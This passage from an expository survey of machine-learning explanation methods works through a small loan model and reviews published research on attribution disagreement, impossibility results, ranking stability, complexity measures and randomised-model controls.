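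A complete set of records doesn't show that an explanation is accurate or useful, as Zhong acknowledges. One author made the classifications, no second coder checked them, and there was no user study. A second coder might disagree with some of them, such as the entries for LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model on altered inputs, but Zhong lists the results under outputs for LIME and includes the queries only in the additional analysis for SHAP. GFGE is weakest on data attribution, a strength of Zhang and colleagues' scheme, because the paper's table of ten families of methods has no entry for it.

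*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a more detailed form with 36 items on a method's functions, operation, usability, safety and validation. The completed sheet for LIME notes, for example, that its results can vary between runs and that features in tables must be readable. It also states that LIME's coefficients leak no information, which seems too generous because LIME can recover the weights of a model that is itself a weighted sum. A lender could still use such a sheet to rule out unsuitable methods before testing any.

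### A procedure for comparing methods

These schemes describe methods but don't choose between them. Together with a working definition, they suggest a short procedure:

1. Fix the question, the recipient and the test.
2. Profile each method on the data, model and information axes, and drop any that cannot address the question or that nobody has the access to run.
3. Measure how much each remaining explanation improves the recipient's performance on the test.

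Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers state what they are explaining and to whom, and that they specify the task, the stakeholders and the criteria for success before evaluating an explanation. Their checklist for papers also includes whether some experiment could refute the main claim.

Specifying the question can be harder than it seems. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers models whose behaviour affects the data they later learn from. A lender's model could be one, since the lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Without one early borrower, the model might have approved different people, which would have changed the later records. An analyst who asks how much that borrower affected today's model has to decide whether to keep the later records fixed or let them change. The paper argues that disputes in this area usually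 come from such differences in the question, not from the quality of the estimates.

The measurement can start with a computer program in place of a person. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained such a program on the information that people would receive and tested whether it could do the same task as them. The tasks were predicting a model's output, judging whether raising a feature would raise the output, and detecting errors in training data. When the program did much better with one explanation than with another, people showed a similar gap.

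Chen and colleagues intend these simulations to narrow the candidates for a user study, not to replace it. The program has none of the biases that affect people's decisions, and small differences in its accuracy may not carry over to people. It might also miss something that a person with relevant experience would notice. Dhurandhar and colleagues similarly suggest that simple models could serve as lower bounds on what people can handle, though this assumption needs testing.

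Results for one task may not hold for another. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measured the value of explanations against what participants could do without them. The tasks included detecting fake hotel reviews and judging whether reviews of books and beers were positive. As a control, the fake-review task also included heat maps that highlighted random words. The value of the explanations differed substantially between the tasks.

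### A loan model with four records

The whole procedure can be carried out by hand on a very small loan model. For each of four past borrowers, the lender knows whether the person had a job (*J* = 1 if so) and a past default (*D* = 1 if so), and has rated how well the person repaid. It fits a weighted sum to these ratings by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. The lender approves anyone the model scores at 7 or more.

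| Record | Job | Past default | Repayment rating | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | 5 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| 2 | Yes | No | 8 | 8.5 | Approve |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 1.5 | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | 6 | 5.5 | Refuse |

The two borrowers with jobs have an average rating of 7, and the two without have an average of 3, so a job is worth 4 points. The averages with and without a default are 3.5 and 6.5, so a default costs 3 points. A constant of 4.5 makes the average score equal the average rating. The model is therefore

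score = 4.5 + 4*J* − 3*D*

A new applicant has a job and a past default, like borrower 4. She scores 5.5, and the lender refuses her.

For *feature attribution*, the analyst compares her with someone who has neither a job nor a default. The job contributes +4 and the default −3. The model adds these contributions, so the order in which the analyst switches the features doesn't matter, and the two numbers are also the Shapley values. LIME would give the same numbers with any neighbourhood if its penalty for using many features were off.

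For *data attribution*, the analyst removes one record at a time and refits the model. Without record 4, the model fits the other three exactly and gives the applicant 5 + 3 − 4 = 4. Record 4 therefore raised her score by 1.5. If the analyst removes any other record, the model fits record 4 exactly and gives her 6, so each of the others lowered her score by 0.5. An influence function would estimate these effects as +0.375 and −0.125. It ranks the records correctly but estimates each effect at a quarter of its actual size, because removing one of four records is a large change.

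For *component attribution*, suppose that the developers have built the same model from two internal units. One computes *J* − *D* and has a weight of 3.5, while the other computes *J* + *D* and has a weight of 0.5:

score = 4.5 + 3.5(*J* − *D*) + 0.5(*J* + *D*)

This gives every applicant the same score as before. For the woman with a job and a default, the first unit computes 0 and the second computes 2, so they contribute 0 and +1. The first unit has by far the larger weight but appears to have done nothing, because her job and her default cancel out in it.

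For a *counterfactual explanation*, the analyst reruns the model without the default and reports, "Without the default, you would have scored 8.5 and been approved."

The scores +4, +1.5 and +1 are all in points on the same scale, but ranking them would be a mistake because each is based on a different comparison. The first compares her with someone who has no job, the second compares two trained models, and the third compares the present model with one in which a unit outputs zero. The feature scores add up to 1, the difference between her score and the comparison case's, while the influence scores add up to 0.

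*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also warns that most feature attributions don't show the effect of changing something in the world unless further assumptions hold. The +4 for a job shows how the model uses that fact. Getting a job might also help someone avoid a default, and so eventually raise their score by more than 4 points.

| Method | Data axis | Model axis | Information axis |
|---|---|---|---|
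| Feature attribution | Needs readable features and a comparison case | Needs only outputs | Points for her job and her default |
| Data attribution | Needs the training records | Needs the training procedure | A number for each past borrower |
| Component attribution | Needs her application | Needs access to the units | A number for each unit |
| Counterfactual | Needs features that someone can sensibly change | Needs only outputs | One alternative outcome |

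### Predicting all four decisions

Suppose the question is how the model treats different kinds of applicant. The recipient is an applicant who knows what the two features are and that the lender refused her. In the test, she predicts the model's decision for each of the four combinations of job and default, tossing a coin when she is unsure. A prediction counts as an error if it differs from the model's decision.

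She starts out certain of one answer, her own refusal. If she tosses a coin for each of the other three, she makes 1.5 mistakes out of 4 on average, an error of 0.375. The δ of each explanation is therefore her remaining error divided by 0.375.

| What she receives | Decisions she knows | Expected error | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Influence scores alone | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
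| Contributions of unlabelled units | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Feature points alone | 3 | 0.125 | 1/3 |
| Feature points, her score and the threshold | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence scores, the records with their ratings, and the threshold | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The units' meanings and weights, her score and the threshold | 4 | 0 | 0 |

From the counterfactual, she knows the outcome for someone with a job and no default, but she has to guess the outcomes in the two cases without a job. Knowing her own score and the threshold would not help with these, because the counterfactual gives no information about how much a job counts.

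The feature points are more useful, provided she knows that the model adds the same points for everyone. Someone with neither a job nor a default scores 1 point less than she does, and someone with a default and no job scores 4 points less, so the lender would refuse them both too. Someone with a job and no default scores 3 points more, but she can't tell whether that is enough until she learns her score (5.5) and the threshold (7).

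Influence scores alone don't help her. If she also sees the past borrowers' features and ratings, she can get all four decisions right by comparing each rating with the threshold of 7, but she doesn't need the influence scores to do this. The comparison also works partly by luck, since the model's scores differ from the ratings by half a point and no rating is that close to 7.

Similarly, she could reconstruct the whole model from her score and the units' meanings and weights, but she learned nothing from component attribution alone. Anyone who reports that an explanation method has a δ of 0 should therefore say exactly what the recipient saw, and also test the accompanying information without the explanation. Here, her score and the threshold alone would leave her error at 0.375, so the improvement comes from the feature points.

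The perfect result for feature points also depends on the model being a weighted sum. Feature points would have misled her about the neural network that penalised missed payments combined with a house move. Based on the Shapley values, she would predict a score of 0.44 for someone with missed payments and no house move, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 and means a refusal. The network gives 0.55, so the lender approves the application.

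### How the ranking depends on the applicant

Applicants can deal with uncertainty in ways other than tossing a coin. One might assume that having a job never hurts and a default never helps, and toss a coin only when those assumptions don't settle the prediction. A pessimist might predict a refusal whenever she is unsure. How an applicant guesses changes both the starting error and the value of each explanation.

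| When the applicant is unsure | Error before | δ for the counterfactual | δ for feature points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tosses a coin | 0.375 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| She assumes jobs help and defaults hurt, then tosses a coin | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| She predicts a refusal | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The pessimist already predicts three decisions correctly, and her only mistake is to predict a refusal for someone with a job and no default. The counterfactual corrects that mistake, while the feature points alone only confirm two refusals she had already predicted. Feature points are therefore better than the counterfactual for the first applicant, equally good for the second and worse for the third, even though the model and the explanations are the same.

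If she also learns her score and the threshold, the feature points reduce the error to zero for all three applicants. But these calculations assume that nobody makes arithmetic mistakes. Two features are easy to add up, but the apartment experiments suggest that eight can be too many. The lender should use the calculation to find out which explanations contain enough information, and then test those on actual applicants.

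The lender may also want to withhold the winning explanation to hide its model from competitors, because her points, her score and the threshold together reveal the entire model. The counterfactual reveals only one other score.

### Other tasks for the same explanations

Now suppose a clerk has time to check only one of the four past records for a data-entry mistake. He wants to pick the one where a wrong rating would have affected this applicant's score most. If he knows the records only by number and picks at random, he has a three-in-four chance of picking the wrong one, so his error is 0.75.

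Influence scores are the best explanation for this task. Record 4 has the largest effect, at 1.5 points compared with 0.5 for each of the others, so the clerk picks it and his error falls to zero. This choice is correct because a one-point mistake in record 4's rating changes the applicant's score by 0.75, while the same mistake in any other record changes it by 0.25. If borrower 4's rating should have been 8 instead of 6, correcting it would raise the applicant's score to 7, enough for the lender to approve her. Any other rating would have to be wrong by 6 points to change the decision.

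| Explanation | δ for predicting the four decisions | δ for choosing the record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature points, score and threshold | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 2/3 | 1 |
| Contributions of unlabelled units | 1 | 1 |
| Influence scores alone | 1 | 0 |

The clerk has to go by the size of the influence and ignore its sign. Record 4 raised the applicant's score, so if he looked only for records that had lowered it, he would check one of the other three. Influence shows only that a mistake in a record would matter, not that the record contains one.

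If the clerk could see the borrowers' features, he might choose record 4 without any explanation, since it matches the applicant exactly. His error before the explanation would then be zero, and influence scores could not reduce it. With 100,000 past borrowers, many would match the applicant on a few basic facts, so he could no longer pick out one record by resemblance.

Component attribution for this applicant alone could mislead an engineer who wants to simplify the model. Removing the unit that contributed 0 would leave her score unchanged but make the lender refuse everyone, including people with a job and no default. Removing the unit that contributed +1 would leave all four decisions unchanged. The engineer needs the contributions for all four kinds of applicant. Their average size is 1.75 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second, so the second is the one to remove.

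The applicant may care about none of these tasks and only want to know how to get a loan within a year. She can't act on the counterfactual, though it seems suited to that question, because she can't undo a past default. In Zhong's terms, the counterfactual's feasibility is unresolved. The feature points show that she already has the only other thing that raises her score, so she would do better to ask the lender when the default will drop off her record.

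## How comparisons of explanation methods go wrong

Ranking the feature, data and component scores from the four-record example would have been a mistake. Published comparisons of explanation methods contain this mistake and several others that are harder to spot.

### Rivals that address different questions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature pushed the prediction up or down. They didn't mind differences in the raw numbers the methods assigned to features, since 24 of the 25 thought those numbers weren't comparable between methods.

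Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The most lenient is the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common:

feature agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position. If one method ranks late payments, income and debt in that order, and another ranks income, late payments and debt, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

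Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models for tables, text and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and a standard way of estimating SHAP values, which both scored patches of the image, shared 95% of their top patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels produced rankings with a correlation of 0.001. The team also showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and data scientists. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of choosing.

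When methods "disagree", more than one of them may still be right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) had already given a reason to think so in *Explaining by Removing*. They analysed 26 methods that estimate what happens when a model loses access to some of its features, and found that each combines three choices.

| Method | How to remove a feature | Which behaviour to measure | How to summarise the effects |
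|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set it to zero | One prediction | Remove each feature on its own |
| LIME, for tables | Draw a replacement value | One prediction | Fit a weighted sum |
| SHAP | Average over background values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over background values | Error on a whole dataset | Remove each feature on its own |
| SAGE | Average over values that fit the other features | Error on a whole dataset | Shapley value |

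The choices are largely interchangeable, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by mixing them.

Two methods can seem to contradict each other only because they explain different behaviours of the same model. Suppose the lender's network penalises house moves, although moving house is unrelated to repayment or to anything else on the application form. SHAP gives the rejected applicant's move a score of −0.13 because it lowered her result. A permutation test shuffles the column of house moves among the borrowers and measures how much worse the predictions become. The column never helped the predictions, so shuffling it makes them no worse, and the test gives house moves an importance of zero. Both results are correct, and an auditor would want both because she is looking for features that lower people's scores without making the scores more accurate.

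The choice of altered inputs, or *neighbourhood*, matters as well. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, used their shared formula for eight attribution methods, each of which fits a weighted sum to the model, to show how much depends on this choice. The lender's network illustrates the problem. Its scores were 0.80 with neither missed payments nor a recent move, 0.78 with only the move, 0.55 with only missed payments, and 0.31 for the applicant, who had both. If removing a fact means switching it to the value of the borrower who has neither, three methods give these results:

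| Method | House move | Missed payments | Where the weighted sum matches the network | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −0.47 | The applicant, and both versions of her with one fact changed | 0.22 |
| Shapley values | −0.13 | −0.36 | The applicant and the comparison borrower | 0.11 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally | −0.13 | −0.36 | Nowhere | 0.055 |

LIME gives the two facts the same scores as the Shapley values do, but it starts from 0.855 instead of 0.80, so its error is the same size in all four cases. Every weighted sum has a largest error at least this big, because it scores the two facts separately and cannot reproduce the extra penalty of 0.22 for having both. Occlusion is exact for cases close to the applicant but implies a score of 1.02 for someone with neither problem.

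Han and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest simple model. If the model is a weighted sum, this distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, they argue, looking for the best explanation is futile before specifying a neighbourhood. As a basic check, they also suggest testing whether a method can exactly recover a model that is already as simple as the explanation.

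Han and colleagues' analysis fits a pattern that Krishna and colleagues had found on tables of data. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input. But neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. In Han and colleagues' formula, the first pair adds small changes to the input, while the second scales the input towards zero.

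*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree even if neither suits the question. It seems better to choose the question first and compare only the methods that address it.

### Top-ranked features that decide nothing

An applicant who sees "late payments" at the top of a list may assume that late payments determined the decision. Mothilal and colleagues tested this reading by searching for counterfactuals while restricting which features could change. They call a feature *necessary* to the extent that changing it alone can reverse the decision, and *sufficient* to the extent that holding it fixed stops changes in other features from reversing it.

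On a German credit dataset with 20 features, the search found fewer than half of the requested counterfactuals, and often fewer than 30%, when it could change only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. It nearly always succeeded when it could change only the 17 lower-ranked features. It also nearly always succeeded when only the top feature had to stay fixed, so that feature's measured sufficiency was close to zero.

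The comparison is somewhat harsh, because 17 features offer many more ways to reverse a decision than one does. But for some applicants, even changing the top three features together did not reverse the decision. The exception was a dataset from the lending company LendingClub that includes the company's own grade for how likely each loan is to be repaid. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of applicants. Changing it alone almost always produced at least one counterfactual, but its sufficiency was still below 20%.

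The choice of method mattered more in a hospital dataset with over 200 features, where the model predicted whether a patient would be admitted. LIME gave the most importance to the patient's main complaint, SHAP to demographic facts, and a ranking based on counterfactuals to the measurements taken at triage. A hospital that commissioned only one of these analyses could reach very different conclusions about its model depending on which one it chose. Anyone who wants to know what would change a decision should therefore change the inputs and rerun the model rather than infer the answer from a ranking.

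### Reading too much into a score

Suppose the applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Analysts often take a positive attribution for income to mean yes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing if the attribution method is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the comparison data. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of the features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

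The problem occurs even in a model whose only feature is income. The applicant earns $50,000, and the analyst compares her with someone who earns $20,000.

| Income | $20,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Score from model B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Completeness forces the attribution for income to be +0.20 in both models. A small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B, and she cannot tell from the +0.20 which model the lender uses.

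The general theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison data include some values outside the range she is asking about. The other is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy this. Now take any two behaviours inside the range, such as rising and falling, and any rule for choosing between them on the basis of the attribution. The theorem states that

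specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right when the second holds. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues leave the model unchanged inside the range and adjust it outside until the attribution equals any number they like.

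This is a worst-case result, so the methods could work better on real models, but the evidence is not encouraging. For a very simple family of random curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

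Attribution can still answer some questions. Most methods describe a weighted sum correctly, which is why the applicant in the four-record example could rely on her feature points. For a small enough change, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. A complete method also divides up the total difference from a comparison case, as designed. For other questions about what would happen if a feature changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model many times. In their experiments, they determined the right answers with 20 reruns per feature, which would cost a lender almost nothing.

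*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a recipient must already know about a model to learn anything from an explanation. Suppose a loan applicant receives a score and an explanation of it. The analysis starts with all the models the lender might be using and discards those that would give her a different score. It then discards those that would give her a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if this second step reduces the number of possible patterns of predictions for other people.

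SHAP values and Anchor's rules are not informative in this sense if the lender's model might be a decision tree of any size, and gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if it might be any smooth function. All four become informative once the recipient knows a suitable limit on the model, such as a maximum depth for the tree or a maximum rate at which the score can change.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would score 0.52 with an income of $55,000, and that the cut-off is 0.5. If the score could change by any amount between nearby incomes, she would know nothing about her score at $54,000. If the lender adds that an extra $1,000 never changes the score by more than 0.01, she knows that any income from $53,000 to $57,000 would be enough, all else being equal. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest adding information about the model's stability to explanations. Their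 result also means that a method's success on small trees is no evidence that it will work on a large network.

### Different explanations for matching predictions

Two models can make nearly the same predictions for different reasons. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured how often this happens with tables of data. For 13 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets, they drew 100 random splits into training and test data. They retrained each model on each split, ranked the features by their importance to the whole model, and compared the top ten features using

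average overlap = (1/*k*) · Σ |A*d* ∩ B*d*| / *d*, for *d* from 1 to *k*

where A*d* and B*d* are the top *d* features in the two lists. Features near the top count more because they appear in more of the terms. If one list is income, debt, late payments and the other is income, late payments, age, the average overlap is (1 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or about 0.72.

On the classification datasets, a linear support vector machine and a form of logistic regression agreed on predictions with a score of 0.917, but their feature rankings had an average overlap of only 0.34. For most pairs of methods, the average overlap was between 0.2 and 0.3. Retraining the same kind of model on a different split of the data could also change the ranking. The logistic regression's rankings had an average overlap of 0.81 across splits of a tumour dataset and 0.22 across splits of a DNA dataset. Gan and colleagues found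 no general link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its rankings, and simple models were not consistently more stable than complex ones.

These figures compare different trained models, so they don't show that the rankings are wrong. The support vector machine and the logistic regression have different weights, and each ranking may describe its own model correctly. If a lender wants to know how its current model works, it doesn't matter that another model would have a different ranking. But if the lender wants to learn which facts about borrowers predict repayment, a ranking that changes with a random split of the records is poor evidence.

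Some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose income and rent rise together almost perfectly among the lender's borrowers. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on rent. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other. A stable ranking would have to be the same for both, and a complete ranking, which never declares a tie, would have to put one feature ahead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can meet all three requirements in such cases. The lender could give up completeness by averaging over many models and reporting that income and rent are tied.

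Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness. In a separate test by Gan and colleagues, one clustering method sorted bees into almost identical groups on every run (stability 0.993), but the groups matched the true species with a score of only 0.472.

A comparison should therefore repeat whichever step could change its conclusion. For a claim about one model, that might mean rerunning LIME with new random copies of the application. A claim about borrowers in general requires retraining the model on different samples of the records.

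### Counting parts instead of testing people

Because user studies take time, researchers often treat a model's size as a measure of its interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) did this cautiously when comparing 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, counting the non-zero weights in linear models and the nodes in decision trees. One method that searches for the smallest adequate tree produced smaller trees than the standard method, but they were slightly less accurate and took about 100 times as long to train.

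They made such comparisons only within a family of models because, in their view, nothing comparable exists across families. For example, they considered it impossible to compare a formula with a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar training examples. The same difficulty arises with a prototype model, which compares each applicant with a few typical borrowers. Suppose the lender has one model with eight non-zero weights and another with five prototypes, each described by ten facts.

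| What someone counts | Sparse linear model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 8 weights | 5 borrowers |
| Numbers to read | 8 | 50 |

The prototype model is simpler by the first count and the sparse model by the second, and there is no neutral reason to prefer either count. Both counts also leave out the work the loan officer has to do. She multiplies and adds to use the sparse model, but to use the prototype model she has to judge which past borrower the applicant most resembles. That judgment may take only a moment, but it gives the wrong answer if her sense of resemblance differs from the model's formula.

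Counts can also mislead within a single family of models. A tree with many nodes may need only a few questions per applicant. In a polynomial model, Billa and colleagues counted a term that multiplies two features the same as a term with one, although they acknowledge that it is harder to follow. They describe their counts as bounds on the mental effort a model requires, but they did not test this on people. The apartment experiments support using such counts to judge how well people can predict a model's output, but not how well they notice its mistakes.

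A lender could reasonably use node counts to choose between two trees of similar accuracy, but to choose between a tree and a set of prototypes, it would need to give officers the same task with each and compare the results.

### Leaving out the control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed the test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar results for neural networks, where a method produces a plausible explanation of a network that has learned nothing.

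In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced an early control for this problem by replacing the parameters of trained image classifiers with random ones. Heat maps of the important pixels could still look convincing after the change. If a map looks much the same before and after, it cannot show what the network learned. Later researchers found similar results with other methods. For example, sparse autoencoders produce features that seem meaningful even from untrained language models.

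*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a statistical test. The analyst applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with random parameters, scores each result in the same way, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies do as well as the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible *p* is then 1/21.

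The paper tests this on linear probes, which classify a network's activations. In BERT, a language model from 2018, a probe on any layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the probes on the randomised versions. The random networks did well because the words carry much of the information, and some of it survives random processing. A researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would credit the network with information that was already in its input.

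The control can also support a claim. Probes on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the representations passed through randomised layers, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

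Different controls test different claims. Randomising a whole network tests whether its training mattered, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block mattered. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can find a pattern where none exists. The paper calls passing these controls "a low bar", and none of them rules out that several incompatible accounts of a mechanism fit equally well.

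Its framework also excludes studies of what people understand, which need their own controls. The lender could give one group of loan officers real explanations, a second group explanations in the same format from a randomised network, and a third group no explanations. If the first two groups predict the model's decisions equally well, the officers have not learned anything specific to the lender's model. A fourth group could receive only a hint that reveals the model's answer, to check whether the real explanations help only because they reveal it too.

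### What a comparison should report

- The object, the question, the recipient and the pass mark, all chosen before anyone sees the results.
- For each attribution method, how it removes features, which behaviour it measures, how it summarises the effects, and which comparison data and neighbourhood the analyst chose.
- The kinds of model tested, with any limits on their size or on how sharply their outputs can change.
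- How well the recipient does with no explanation, and how well someone could answer the question by simply rerunning the model.
- How much the results vary across repeated runs, retrained models and recipients, whichever of these the claim depends on.
- The result of the same test with a randomised model or a sham explanation.
- The evidence that any substitute measure, such as a node count, predicts how well recipients do.
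- Which methods the test cannot compare, without a rank for any of them.
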